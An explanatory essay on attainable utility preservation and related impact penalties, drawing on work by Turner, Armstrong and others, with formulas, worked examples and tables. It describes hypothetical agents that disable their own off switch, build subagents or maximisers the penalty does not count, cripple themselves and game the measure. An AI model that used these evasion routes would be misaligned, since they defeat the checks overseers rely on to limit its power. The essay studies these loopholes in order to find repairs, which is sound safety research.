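Here s is the current state, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of the i-th auxiliary reward if the agent takes action a first, with later rewards discounted. The agent's score for an action is then

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The division turns the penalty into a share of what the agent could already achieve.

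Suppose the paperclip agent has two auxiliary rewards, one for making staples and one for keeping the bench clean. If it does nothing for a step, it could still earn 10 from staples and 20 from the bench. Bending a paperclip uses some wire, so the staples figure falls to 9.9 and the penalty is 0.1. Buying a factory would raise the figures to 40 and 35, for a penalty of 30 + 15 = 45. Dividing each penalty by 30, the total available after doing nothing, gives 0.003 for the paperclip and 1.5 for the factory. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, buying the factory lowers the agent's reward by about 1, which is as much as it earns in those experiments for completing a task.

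### Why many goals should add up to power

Alex Turner first proposed the idea in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which treats power as a position from which it is easier to achieve almost any goal. If that is right, designers don't have to choose the auxiliary rewards carefully. Money, factories and computers help with making staples, statues and most other things, so an agent that acquires them will do better on nearly any reward the designers pick. An agent that turns the planet into paperclips uses up the resources that other goals need, so it will do worse on nearly all of them. The post also proves that whenever an agent changes its ability to pursue one goal, it changes its ability to pursue at least one other.

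Turner and colleagues tested AUP with randomly generated rewards in five small grids. They used thirty rewards by default, but as few as five were enough. The full version got the best outcome in every grid. Among other things, the agent avoided pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling its own off switch. Changing one design choice at a time made it fail. With an inaction baseline, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back on the belt. With a penalty on losses only, it disabled the off switch, because staying on increases what an agent can achieve.

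The off switch also shows how a penalty on power can be too small. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step in which the agent is still running, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling it at the first step gives an attainable utility of 250. Doing nothing at the first step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second. The penalty is therefore 1, although the agent has saved itself from a loss of 250. Turner and colleagues correct this with inaction rollouts. Without them, power that the agent could take at the next step counts as power it already has, so an agent that could launch an obedient army of machines at any moment would incur hardly any penalty for launching one now.

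AUP measures changes in the robot's abilities, although the point of avoiding side effects is to protect people's abilities. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Turner about this in an interview, since a broken vase is a loss to its owner. Turner answered that a robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's. He added that as long as people can correct the robot, its remaining ability to do what they want limits how badly off they can be. Using the robot's abilities in place of people's makes AUP an indexical measure, because every Q in the formula belongs to one particular robot.

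In a 2018 post, Turner recalled a dilemma that had nearly persuaded him that impact had no simple definition. If an agent penalises itself for all effects on the world, it has an incentive to stop other agents from having any. If it leaves out other agents' effects, it has an incentive to get them to do what it would be penalised for doing itself. Measuring changes in the agent's own abilities instead was supposed to avoid the dilemma, because nobody would have to decide which agent caused which effects.

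### A robot with a spare robot in pieces

Armstrong tested that hope in 2020 with a series of gridworlds in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A robot, A, can stand still or move one square per turn, horizontally or vertically. It can also speak and handle anything in the eight squares around it. Three of the objects within its reach are the parts of a second robot, SA, which can do everything A can once A assembles it.

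The task is to press a blue button in the east. A earns a reward the first time any robot moves onto the button, discounted by a factor γ per turn, so an earlier press earns more. The penalty is based on a single auxiliary reward, R, which is 1 the first time any robot moves onto a red button. A does not receive R, but it is penalised for changes in how well it could earn R.

If A is d turns from the red button, its attainable utility for R is γᵈ, which it gets by walking straight there. A starts 8 turns away. If γ is 0.9, a figure chosen here for illustration, its attainable utility at the start is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. On the square next to the button, it would be 0.9. The red button stands for something that would make the robot powerful, so A's closeness to it represents A's power.

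Two corridors lead to the blue button. The short one takes 9 turns but passes right by the red button, while the winding one takes 28 turns and stays away from it. A door just before the blue button lets robots through only from west to east. A robot that has gone through cannot get back to the red button, so being near the red button on the far side of the door gives the robot no extra power.

### Helpers under the stepwise baseline

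With a stepwise inaction baseline, A can build SA and set it loose without any penalty at all:

1. A assembles SA beside itself, leaving off the legs. A's quickest way to the red button is still to walk, so its attainable utility is unchanged.
2. A programs SA to do nothing for two turns and after that to do whatever A wants it to do.
3. A attaches the legs and switches SA on. If A set off for the red button now, SA would stand still for long enough not to help or hinder it, so the attainable utility is again unchanged.
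4. A does nothing from then on, which keeps the penalty at zero whatever SA does.

AUP measures what A could achieve if it started pursuing R, and A can program the subagent, SA, to keep that value constant. In general, SA should be ready to help or obstruct A by just enough to keep A's attainable utility the same if A ever pursues R. Once it is clear that A is doing something else, SA has no restrictions. A commenter on Armstrong's *Appendix*, a related post on how a subagent could become powerful, suggested that the agent treats itself as special, since the measure is based on hypothetically giving it other goals, while it can treat the subagent's behaviour as known. Armstrong agreed that this was part of the explanation.

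*Appendix* has a more vivid version. The robot, A, works in a very long corridor with alcoves every three squares, each containing a glowing square that permanently gives a robot the power to teleport. The red button is out of reach on foot, so A's ability to get there depends on how far it is from the nearest glowing square. A large enough penalty makes A always stay exactly two moves from the nearest one, so it zigzags along the corridor to the blue button without ever gaining the power, which is how AUP should work. But if A has parts available, it can assemble SA in the square beside it and then stand still while SA walks to the nearest glowing square and teleports to the blue button. A does better this way whenever the walk would take at least three turns longer than the building.

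One commenter doubted that SA would be so free, because if SA has to keep A's abilities constant, weakening A would incur a large penalty unless SA could undo it. Armstrong replied that SA might not have to be constrained at all after A's first action. This is correct for a stepwise baseline without rollouts, under which SA could even dismantle the idle A.

Idle rollouts remove this loophole, as they do for relative reachability, and the results for the inaction baseline then apply. But the rollouts have to use the same default behaviour as the baseline. If the simulated A follows some other policy while the real A does nothing, SA can behave well whenever A follows that policy and act without restriction otherwise. Armstrong corrected this part of his post after a reader found a flaw. Turner and colleagues' agents simulated only up to the ninth step of an episode, which would not cover a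 successor that began work on the tenth.

### The inaction baseline, with a penalty on gains

Had A never acted, it would still be 8 turns from the red button. Its attainable utility in the inaction baseline is therefore always γ⁸. Armstrong considers gains and losses separately and begins with gains, where the penalty in each turn is

max(V − γ⁸, 0)

and V is A's current attainable utility for R. The table shows what this does to three ways of pressing the blue button, with γ at 0.9.

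| Plan | Turns to the blue button | Highest value of V | Highest penalty in any turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A walks the short corridor | 9 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| A walks the winding corridor | 28 | 0.43 | 0 |
| A stays put and SA walks the short corridor | 9, plus the time to build SA | 0.43 | 0 |

If the penalty has a high enough weight, A will not take the short corridor itself, but it will send SA that way if building SA takes fewer than 19 turns. When SA passes the red button, SA is one step from pressing it, but V is still 0.43 because A is at home, 8 turns from the button.

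Armstrong objects that the obvious fix, adding SA's abilities to the penalty, would first require defining what counts as a subagent and what it could have done. SA might not make choices at all. It could be the rolling boulder mentioned earlier, whose momentum takes it past the red button, and it makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south.

A can evade the penalty only by giving up control of SA. If SA would obey when A shouted "go south" as SA passed the red button, A could have the button pressed in one turn and V would rise to 0.9, so an obedient SA would have to use the winding corridor, just like A. AUP therefore covers successors that remain under the agent's command, since their power is part of the agent's own, but not successors that nobody commands, the kind people have most reason to fear.

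### "Do not gain the power to do this" becomes "do not do this"

The inaction baseline places some limits on SA. Suppose the red button is in the middle of the short corridor, so that a robot has to step on it to get through. If SA is programmed to go that way, A can get the red button pressed just by waiting, so V rises towards 1 as SA approaches, and A incurs the penalty. SA therefore has to go the long way round. A may still want to build SA, because SA can approach the blue button by a route that would bring A itself too near the red one.

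Armstrong then changes the auxiliary reward so that it is given only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. SA can now walk straight across, as long as it pauses on the button for one extra turn to make the number even. A would be penalised for doing the same, because the measure is based on what A could get if it pursued the reward, and in that case A would not stay for the extra turn.

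The comparison used for relative reachability explains why this happens with any auxiliary reward. As before, a is what A could achieve with SA following its program, and p is what the two could achieve if both tried. If r is the reward that their actual behaviour would earn, then

r ≤ a ≤ p

The first inequality holds because trying to earn the auxiliary reward cannot yield less of it than not trying. The penalty discourages A from letting a rise above the baseline value b. Keeping a at or below b also keeps r at or below b, so the robots cannot actually earn more of the auxiliary reward than A could have earned from its baseline position. But the penalty puts no limit on p, the pair's real power.

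Armstrong describes the change as a move from attainable utility to twenty billion questions. A still has to avoid gaining the ability to change certain things, whereas SA only has to avoid changing them. The comparison makes AUP look slightly better than it is. For twenty billion questions, Armstrong and Levinstein chose facts that any seizure of power would disturb, at least in part, and they penalise disturbances in any direction. AUP's random rewards aren't chosen for this purpose, and SA only has to avoid pushing them too high. A world full of paperclips would probably score only moderately on most random rewards. If so, a maximiser could fill the world with paperclips without earning more of any auxiliary reward than A could have earned by trying.

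### Losses of power

The other half of the measure, which penalises losses of attainable utility, is harder to evade. A cannot avoid this penalty by building a robot that works independently at A's expense. Armstrong shows this in a different layout, where A starts 15 turns from the red button and SA has no legs. To make SA mobile, A has to give SA its own legs, and V then falls from γ¹⁵ to zero.

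SA could make up for this by going to the red button within 15 turns. But the button gives its reward only once, so after SA has pressed it, A has nothing left to gain and V is zero again. If SA does not go, A cannot get the button pressed in time and V has fallen anyway. Either way, A incurs a penalty for as long as it has no legs.

An obedient SA solves the problem. If A can order SA to go to the red button, A's power is intact even though A cannot move. A can then send SA past the red button to the blue one, provided SA stays close enough to reach the red button if ordered, though A never has to give that order.

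AUP penalises gains in A's power, which favours a successor that A does not control, but it also penalises losses, which favours one that A does control. Armstrong's answer is a successor that A controls just enough to avoid both penalties. In the first layout, if only SA has legs, it must go to the red button when A asks and take exactly 8 turns to get there. Armstrong compares this to someone who wants to carry little cash without losing the ability to get more, and so spends whatever cash he has but keeps his bank card.

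In the extreme case, A is shut inside SA and never says anything. SA has promised to obey A, but only in certain circumstances that will never arise. The penalty still measures A's attainable utilities, which are where they should be. SA has A's goals with fewer restrictions, and the penalty does not stop it from becoming very powerful.

With thirty auxiliary rewards instead of one, SA would have to balance thirty such promises at once. Armstrong admits that this is a lot of constraints and concludes only that A could "probably" build a suitable subagent. He thinks so because he could find workable programs himself, an advanced agent has far more actions to choose from than a robot on a grid, and a powerful SA can keep many promises that a simple machine could not. SA also only has to incur a smaller penalty than A would by acting itself, and almost anything useful that A does will incur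 some penalty.

### Tying one's own hands

An agent can use the loophole without a second robot, because a penalty based on what the agent could do in future shrinks when the agent removes some of its options. If A can stop itself from turning while it walks, it can go down the short corridor and straight past the red button. Since it can't turn south, V doesn't rise and A incurs no penalty for a gain. Building a successor is a particularly flexible way to remove options, since the builder can decide exactly which actions to rule out.

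A crude restriction of this kind would incur the penalty on losses, because a robot that can never change direction can never reach the red button. The robot would need a restriction it could lift slowly. If A were one step from the button, a lock that took seven turns to release would leave it exactly eight turns away, as it was at the start.

Armstrong summarises his results in two tables. The first gives the answer for each kind of penalty and each baseline.

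| Impact penalty | Does a subagent neutralise it with a stepwise baseline? | With an inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical | Yes | No |
| Indexical, on losses of power | Yes | No |
| Indexical, on gains of power | Yes | Mostly |

The second compares three named proposals, all with the inaction baseline.

| Proposal | Could the agent build a subagent? | Would the subagent neutralise the penalty? |
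|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility preservation | Probably | Mostly |

The entries under the stepwise baseline cover versions without idle rollouts. "Mostly" reflects the remaining restriction that the robots may not actually earn too much of any auxiliary reward.

Moving from the stepwise to the inaction baseline therefore helps AUP less than it helps the other two, and brings back the problem of offsetting. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that neither baseline always represents a safe policy, and both can encourage an agent to do nothing in environments with complicated dynamics.

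### Carl and the vase

One commenter under Armstrong's illustrated post restated the loophole for the original AUP formula. An agent that wants to achieve an auxiliary goal without being penalised for the ability to do so can build and release a subagent that is slightly worse at the goal than itself. The commenter then considered removing the comparison with doing nothing and penalising any high attainable utility, but this would give the agent an incentive to stop people from becoming good at the goal too. The commenter concluded that the loophole exists because the measure does not distinguish between humans and subagents.

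To show how hard that distinction is to draw, the commenter asked who is responsible when Carl, the son of Alice and Bob, walks around and breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age and many other things, and people use a complex set of rules to settle such questions. The commenter expected that a robust impact measure would likewise have to include a good deal of detail about its particular environment.

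Turner disagreed. He wrote that there was already evidence that simple measures scale well to complex environments, and he called responsibility a red herring in impact measurement. He also thought the commenter had misdescribed the proposed change. He thought the change would stop people from optimising the auxiliary reward in a fully observable world, but might be a decent idea in a partially observable one.

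*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* found that a single randomly generated reward was enough to prevent many side effects in SafeLife. But the SafeLife agent cannot build another agent, so this result doesn't address the commenter's worry about agents that can. In the AXRP interview, while discussing what an agent should do by default, Filan similarly remarked that in these gridworlds "you can't build massive computers that do your bidding".

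Turner largely agreed with Armstrong about the loophole. In a comment on *Appendix*, he wrote that an agent could make the formal measure of its power diverge from its actual power, and that solving this was probably the main open problem in impact measurement. He later proposed a revised penalty on gains in the agent's ability to pursue its own main goal. By the time of the AXRP interview, he was less hopeful about using AUP on very advanced systems, partly because companies would face pressure to keep raising the permitted level of impact.

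The dilemma from 2018 therefore returns in a different form. AUP does not attribute effects to anyone, so the agent has no incentive to stop people from changing the world. For the same reason, it can avoid the penalty by building another agent to act for it, if the new agent's actions don't count as the first agent's abilities.

### What a satisfied robot would do

Armstrong's robot builds SA to help with the task. Suppose the building takes 5 turns. The blue button is then worth 0.9¹⁴, or 0.23, if A sends SA, and 0.9²⁸, or 0.05, if A takes the winding corridor. That difference doesn't matter to a satisfied robot whose capped goal is to have the button pressed within 40 turns with a probability of at least 0.95. If both plans are reliable, they tie on this primary goal, so only the penalty can make the robot prefer one to the other.

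The table gives the result for four cases under the inaction baseline. "Above 0" means that A would incur some penalty.

| Penalty covers | One-way door? | Deadline | A walks the winding corridor | A sends SA | Satisfied robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Yes | 40 turns | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Gains | Yes | 20 turns | Too late | 0 | Sends SA |
| Gains | No | 40 turns | Above 0 | 0 | Sends SA |
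| Gains and losses | Yes | 40 turns | Above 0 | 0 | Sends SA |

In the top row, the penalty allows the robot to build the successor, but the robot has no reason to. The cap has removed the motive that Armstrong gave his robot, so the robot is merely indifferent to building a successor, like a plain satisficer. This is less dangerous than having a reason to delegate.

In the other rows, the second goal, which was meant to make the robot leave the world alone, gives it a reason to build the successor SA. With a deadline of 20 turns, A could still succeed by walking down the short corridor, but it would incur a penalty that SA avoids. Without the one-way door, the winding corridor also brings A close to the red button at the end. When the penalty covers losses too, as it does in AUP, A cannot walk to the blue button without changing its distance from the red one. Staying at home and sending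 SA is the only plan with no penalty.

The robot's errand, however, is over once SA presses the blue button, and neither of the robot's goals gives it a reason to make SA do anything more. If A copied its goals into SA, which may be the easiest option, SA's primary goal would also be capped. Armstrong assumed that SA would share A's goals, with the penalty still referring to A. His robot had an uncapped desire to press the button sooner, so its successor had a use for more power. A satisfied robot's successor has no such use for more power once the task is safe.

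For the paperclip agent, AUP that penalises both gains and losses gives some protection against plan C in its simplest form. An independent maximiser would use up the wire, the metal and eventually everything else the agent would need for staples or a clean bench. The agent's attainable utilities would collapse, and the penalty on losses would make plan C score far worse than bending the wire by hand. An obedient maximiser that let the agent use its factories would also score badly, because the penalty would count this as an enormous gain.

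A maximiser would keep the penalty low only if it were committed to helping the agent with any auxiliary reward, up to the level the agent could have reached by itself and no further. An agent that took the first adequate plan would be unlikely to arrive at such a program by accident. But the satisfied agent searches for the plan with the lowest penalty, and a commitment of this kind lowers the penalty.

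Suppose bending the clips by hand uses wire and reduces the agent's attainable utilities by 0.001, while plan B's machine wastes a little more and reduces them by 0.002. A more capable successor could make the ten clips and then replace the wire. Armstrong notes that a subagent may have to compensate its builder for the resources used to build it, and one that did this exactly would reduce the penalty to zero. The ordering (min(p, 0.95), −I) then ranks this successor above both plan A and plan B. The successor has to be more capable when it has more auxiliary rewards to balance.

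So AUP can give a satisfied agent an incentive to build a capable successor without giving it an incentive to build a maximiser. A successor that makes ten clips, replaces the wire and waits for orders has a penalty of zero. With a stepwise baseline and no rollouts, a successor that makes ten clips, replaces the wire and then turns the rest of the world into clips also has a penalty of zero, as long as it would have kept its promises if the agent had asked. With the inaction baseline, the second successor must also keep every auxiliary reward at or below its baseline level. If it does, the two machines rank equally under the agent's two goals.

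## A repair that penalises gains on the agent's own goal

A successor can evade AUP because the abilities it has to hold constant serve goals the agent doesn't care about. The paperclip agent has no use for staples, so it loses nothing by letting a successor hold the agent's stapling ability constant. In 2020 Turner proposed dropping the auxiliary rewards and penalising the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal.

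He illustrated the loophole with an auxiliary reward for staying switched on. The agent could build a machine that watches its behaviour and, if it ever starts pursuing survival for its own sake, holds its chance of surviving at the original level. The agent could then gain any amount of power while its measured ability to survive stayed the same.

Turner's repair is based on his catastrophic convergence conjecture. It holds that goals which don't match human values tend to lead to catastrophe because the best way to pursue them is to seek power. An agent seeks power to get more of its own reward, so penalising it for becoming better at getting that reward should remove its motive for seeking power.

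### How the equation changed

Let R be the agent's own reward, V(s) its attainable utility in state s, and Q(s, a) its attainable utility if the agent takes action a first. As before, ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Turner's first version has the same form as the original penalty, with R in place of the auxiliary rewards:

R(s, a) − λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| / Q(s, ∅)

Q includes the reward for the action itself, so this version penalises the agent for bending a clip worth 1 even if its later prospects are the same as if it had waited. Turner therefore compared only what the agent could obtain afterwards, V(s′) and V(s″), where s′ is the state after the action and s″ the state after waiting. The agent can now collect any amount of reward within a single step without penalty. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if collecting immediate reward is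 safe.

Turner next changed the denominator. Suppose an action raises the attainable reward from 0.98 of the maximum to 0.99. Dividing the gain by 0.98 gives a penalty of only about 0.01λ. Turner thought that an agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 just by being more useful and taking basic security precautions, but that the last few hundredths would probably involve taking power away from people. He divided instead by V(s) − Q(s, ∅), which is what the agent would lose by waiting one step. If that loss is also 0.01, the same gain gives a penalty of about λ. If the agent would lose nothing by waiting, the denominator is zero, and Turner specifies that the agent should do nothing.

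Finally, he removed the penalty on losses. An agent that wants R is already trying to get it, and many mild plans leave the agent less able to get R than its best plan would. The final version is

R(s, a) − λ × max(E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

where E averages over chance events.

Turner tried this in the small grid with an off switch. An agent using a simple version of the original AUP disabled the switch and finished the level whenever λ was 1 or less, while an agent using the new version did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. Krakovna objected that one gridworld was far from enough to validate the method.

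### Why a successor should be no use

Turner anticipated an objection. The agent maximises R minus the penalty, so it might become much better at that while its ability to obtain R itself stayed flat. He answered that the penalty is never negative, and therefore in every state

V(s) ≥ V_AUP(s)

where V_AUP is the most penalised reward the agent could obtain. Limiting the left side also limits the right. An agent's ability to survive can stay flat while its ability to make paperclips soars, but its ability to make paperclips cannot come apart from itself in this way.

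Turner then applied the argument to successors. Suppose the agent builds a machine that keeps Q(s, a) close to Q(s, ∅) from then on, so the penalty stays near zero. If no action is much better than waiting, the agent has also lost the ability to do better at its own goal. Turner asked why it would build such a machine. He allowed that it might want one to smooth out small fluctuations in V, but thought there were plenty of easier ways to do that.

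The inequality is correct, but it still allows the penalised value, V_AUP, to rise as far as the unpenalised value, V. Suppose the agent's best plan is worth 100 clips, and the penalties along the way reduce its score to 20. A successor that removes those penalties raises V_AUP from 20 to 100, while V stays at 100. Turner noted this possibility and said that it didn't strike him as a big deal.

### Armstrong's construction

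Armstrong replied that the argument about successors was wrong, because the states and actions in the equation belong to the original agent. In the notation of his gridworlds, the agent is A and its successor is SA. SA only has to cripple A, so that all of A's actions have the same effect, and then maximise R. If SA makes a thousand clips a day whatever A does, then Q(s, a) and Q(s, ∅) are both very large but equal, so the penalty is zero and A still gets the reward for every clip.

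A's difficulty is in building SA, because each turn of work brings the clips closer than a turn of waiting would. Armstrong described a way round this in private correspondence, which Turner quoted with permission. Turner credited a commenter called Ofer with raising the issue first.

A begins by programming SA. If A finishes building SA on schedule, SA restrains A for one turn and then starts to maximise R. If A finishes one turn late, SA starts maximising R immediately. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains that A should fix the program early and make it hard to change, because the option to reprogram a nearly finished SA might itself count as a gain in power.

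The next table uses invented numbers. Building SA takes three turns, after which it makes one clip per turn forever, and γ is 0.9. The table gives values at the start of the first turn.

| Program | If A builds without a pause | If A pauses on the first turn | Penalty for building on the first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA starts work as soon as it is finished | Starts on turn 4, worth 7.29 | Starts on turn 5, worth 6.56 | 1.11λ |
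| Armstrong's version | Starts on turn 5, worth 6.56 | Starts on turn 5, worth 6.56 | 0 |

A loses one turn of SA's output, worth 0.73, by delaying, but avoids a penalty of 1.11λ that the plain version would incur on each of the three turns.

From the second turn on, when A has already fixed the program, the construction evades the final equation completely only if A has some third action that is better than both building and waiting. If building and waiting are exactly equal and nothing else is better, then waiting is optimal and under Turner's rule A does nothing. Making building very slightly better than waiting doesn't help, because the equation then divides a tiny gain by an equally tiny loss, and the penalty returns to 1.11λ. Armstrong assumed only that building SA was close to optimal, so a better third action may exist. If the denominator were a constant, A would not need one.

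Turner thought that comparing against a random action would work as well as comparing against doing nothing. A commenter suggested that this might work against successors, because A would have to either incur a large penalty or give SA random orders. This would work if SA takes orders from A but not if it ignores A, since a random action by A would then make no more difference than any other.

Armstrong later traced the problem to the agent's freedom to restrict its own future actions, the same weakness as in the original AUP. Turner largely agreed, and wondered whether some design would remove the agent's incentive to restrict itself. Armstrong had not disputed the inequality, but the two still disagreed about how much the remaining loophole proved.

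Turner pointed out that people had repeatedly said AUP was doomed by problems that turned out to be fixable. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of another success after n in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so he would be surprised if this problem were the fatal one. Armstrong jokingly replied that people kept proposing impact measures they thought would work and he kept breaking them, so by the same rule he would be surprised if this one held. Neither argument is strong evidence, since both men were counting the same series of failures and patches. In another comment, Turner thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem had no clean solution, though he hadn't yet thought hard about it.

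### Penalising success

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the new equation measured power. He considered a world without chance events, where reward depends only on the state. There, an agent following its best plan incurs a penalty of λ/γ at every step where some action is better than waiting. The penalty is the same whether the best plan is to bend wire or to conquer the planet.

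Shah concluded that the total penalty for following the best plan for ever would be infinite, but he did not discount the penalties. If they are discounted in the same way as the rewards, they add up to λ/(γ(1 − γ)). Rewards of at most 1 per step add up to no more than 1/(1 − γ), so following the best plan for ever is never worthwhile if λ is greater than γ, but it may be if λ is smaller. His main point still holds, because the penalty depends on how close the agent is to its best plan, not on how dangerous that plan is.

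He also tried a constant denominator, in a world that changes only when the agent acts. The equation then amounts to subtracting a multiple of V(s) in each state, so the agent has a reason to avoid states that are good for its goal. Shah thought this was closer to satisficing than to measuring impact.

The ceiling on the penalty also affects how designers would set λ. Turner proposed starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent did something useful. His earlier result shows that this avoids catastrophe if the penalty for catastrophic plans is at least, say, ten times the penalty for the most disruptive plan the designers would accept. But under Shah's assumptions the penalty for a single step can't exceed λ/γ, and an agent may need only one step to launch a maximiser. An acceptable plan with a single fully penalised step would incur just as large a penalty.

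Another commenter noticed that an agent could reduce the penalty for a gain in power by increasing the denominator. If the agent faces an opportunity worth 100 that will disappear if it waits, an action that raises its later prospects by 10 incurs a penalty of only 0.1λ. The commenter imagined an agent giving up distant galaxies to take control of the Milky Way. Turner replied that designers could keep the reward between 0 and 1, and that some reasonable plan would probably achieve at least 20% of the maximum.

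Turner defended the underlying idea with the example of a paperclip factory. An owner can tell a manager to make a lot of clips this month, but threaten to fire him for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah answered that this makes sense only because the owner has listed what is forbidden. He was unsure whether repairing a broken machine, making the staff work longer hours, or finding better steel that reduces defects would count as forbidden. The same uncertainty applies to plan B, whose machine certainly adds to production capacity, even though it stops at ten.

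Krakovna objected that the revised penalty misses harm that brings the agent no power. Suppose an AI earns its reward by designing new viruses, and one of them escapes and causes a pandemic. If the pandemic doesn't make the AI any better at designing viruses, the revised penalty does not count it, although it would penalise the AI for reading biology textbooks. AUP with random rewards can penalise such damage as a loss, and she thought an impact measure had to be able to do this. Turner replied that he had been trying to address power-seeking by superintelligent systems, not side effects in general. He accepted that Shah and others had given good arguments against his equations, but still thought there might be a better way to express the idea.

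### What happens at the cap

Turner designed the penalty for an agent that always prefers more reward. Applying it to the satisfied paperclip agent extrapolates from his equation, and the numbers here are invented. This agent's own goal is min(p, 0.95), so V(s) is the highest chance of success it could still give itself, capped at 0.95.

In the first case, the agent is below the cap. The bench is bare, and a courier is at the door with wire for plan A, a kit for plan B and the parts for plan C's maximiser. If the agent waits, the courier leaves, and its best chance of making ten clips from scraps is 0.60. In the second case, the agent is at the cap because all three parcels are already on the bench and will still be there at the next step. The last two columns show how much each plan's first step raises V compared with waiting.

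| Plan | Chance of success | Rise in V below the cap | Rise in V at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bend the clips by hand | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0 |
| B: build a machine that stops at ten | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0 |
| C: build a maximiser | 0.9999 | 0.35 | 0 |

The three plans tie in both cases. Any plan that meets the threshold leaves the agent able to reach 0.95, and higher values are capped at that level, so a first step towards C scores the same as a first step towards A. The agent is then as indifferent to building the maximiser as a satisficer with no second goal would be.

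V(s) measures what the agent could achieve, so it reaches the cap of 0.95 as soon as the agent has the means to make the clips, before it has bent any wire.

Turner's rule for a zero denominator makes this worse. At the cap, waiting loses nothing, so the rule requires the agent to do nothing for as long as any plan could still succeed. The step-by-step agents described earlier could end up waiting until only plan C could meet the deadline, but this agent has to wait that long. If the task ranks above the penalty, the agent then launches the maximiser.

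### Counting clips without a cap

Designers could keep the cap on the agent's goal but remove it from the penalty, though the effect depends on which cap they remove. If they measure the best attainable chance of success without the 0.95 limit, the three plans still tie when all the parcels are on the bench. Whatever the agent does now, it could launch the maximiser at the next step, so its best chance is 0.9999 after every plan and after waiting.

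If the penalty instead measures how many clips the agent could make, with no upper limit, it can tell the plans apart. Suppose the maximiser would make 10²⁰ clips and each step of delay reduces their value by 1%. This gives the following results at the first step:

| Plan | Rise in attainable clips compared with waiting | Penalty after Turner's scaling |
|---|---|---|
| A: bend the clips by hand | 0 | 0 |
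| B: build a machine that stops at ten | about 10 | about 10⁻¹⁷λ |
| C: build a maximiser | 10¹⁸ | about 1.01λ |

Turner's penalty leaves out immediate gains, such as a clip bent by hand, and bending one doesn't bring the maximiser any closer to being built. Plan A's penalty is therefore zero, so the agent bends the wire.

The drawback is that making unlimited paperclips is not this agent's own goal, just as making staples was not. A satisfied agent doesn't want an eleventh clip, so it loses nothing by letting a machine limit its clip-making. This weakens Turner's argument that an agent gains nothing by building a machine that limits its ability to get what it wants. The satisfied agent also gives up less under Armstrong's construction, because a maximiser that stands idle for a turn loses an ordinary paperclip agent a turn of output but loses the satisfied agent nothing as long as the ten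 clips arrive by evening. If the agent can avoid the penalty on every turn it spends building, plan C ties with plan A.

Removing the penalty on losses is also harder to justify here. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has no reason to ruin its ability to make them, but a satisfied agent may not mind. Suppose it builds a successor that makes ten paperclips and then turns the rest of the world's metal into staples. The number of paperclips the agent could still make falls from 10²⁰ to almost zero. The revised equation ignores losses, so it penalises this plan no more than it penalises bending the wire by hand.

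To rule it out, designers would have to penalise losses again. Armstrong had been surprised at how well that half of the original AUP worked against his subagents. But penalising both gains and losses essentially restores the original measure, with unlimited paperclips as the one auxiliary reward. A successor could then evade the penalty as before, by promising to keep the agent's clip-making ability exactly where it would have been.

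## When reducing impact is itself a reason to build a successor

The successors described so far make paperclips or press buttons, and the agent benefits from building them when its impact measure fails to count them. The satisfied agent might also want a successor that helps with its second goal, reducing impact. The agent's score is (min(p, 0.95), −I), which caps the first entry but not the second. Once p reaches 0.95, lowering the impact from 0.001 to 0.0009 still improves the score. Impact cannot fall below zero, so a best score exists, but an agent that is unsure of its own effects can keep getting closer to it, much as an agent with no cap on p can keep becoming more certain that it has made its paperclips.

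Arbital illustrates this problem with an agent that has to paint one car pink. A low-impact version would push its remaining impact as close to zero as possible, and might search through very strange plans to improve the twentieth decimal place. Such a search tends to break any impact measure with even a subtle flaw. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, gives an example of a measure with an obvious flaw. An AI that runs a chemical plant is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, so it prefers a reaction that gives off a little toxic waste to one that gives off more of something harmless, such as oxygen.

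For the paperclip agent, one such plan is to build a caretaker, a machine that brings the world back to the baseline and keeps it there. Suppose the ten clips add 0.001 to the agent's total impact on every day they exist, and that building the caretaker adds 0.02 once. If the caretaker removes the daily deviation, it has paid for itself after 20 days. In general, the agent has a reason to build it when

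c < s × T

where c is the impact of building and running the caretaker, s is the impact it saves per day, and T is the number of days the measure covers. The agent could do the same work itself, but not if its operators switch it off in the evening, and not in many places at once.

An impact penalty that counts everything a successor does can still give the agent a reason to build one. Under Armstrong and Levinstein's list of facts, a change counts the same whether the agent or its successor causes it, but a successor that acted as a caretaker and held the price of wire at its usual level would reduce the agent's penalty. How much a caretaker would have to do depends on the baseline.

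### Putting the vase back

With an inaction baseline, the caretaker would undo the first agent's own effects. This is called offsetting, and Krakovna and colleagues' vase experiment shows that even a simple setup can cause it. In a 20-step episode, the agent earns 50 points for lifting the vase off the conveyor belt. After that, like a satisfied agent, it has nothing more to earn, so only the penalty affects what it does next.

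The researchers scaled the results so that 1 was the best possible performance and 0 meant a broken vase. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. An agent penalised using an inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability scored 0, because it put the vase back on the belt after collecting its points. That was the best result from eight penalty weights, ranging from 0.1 to 300, so none of them solved the problem.

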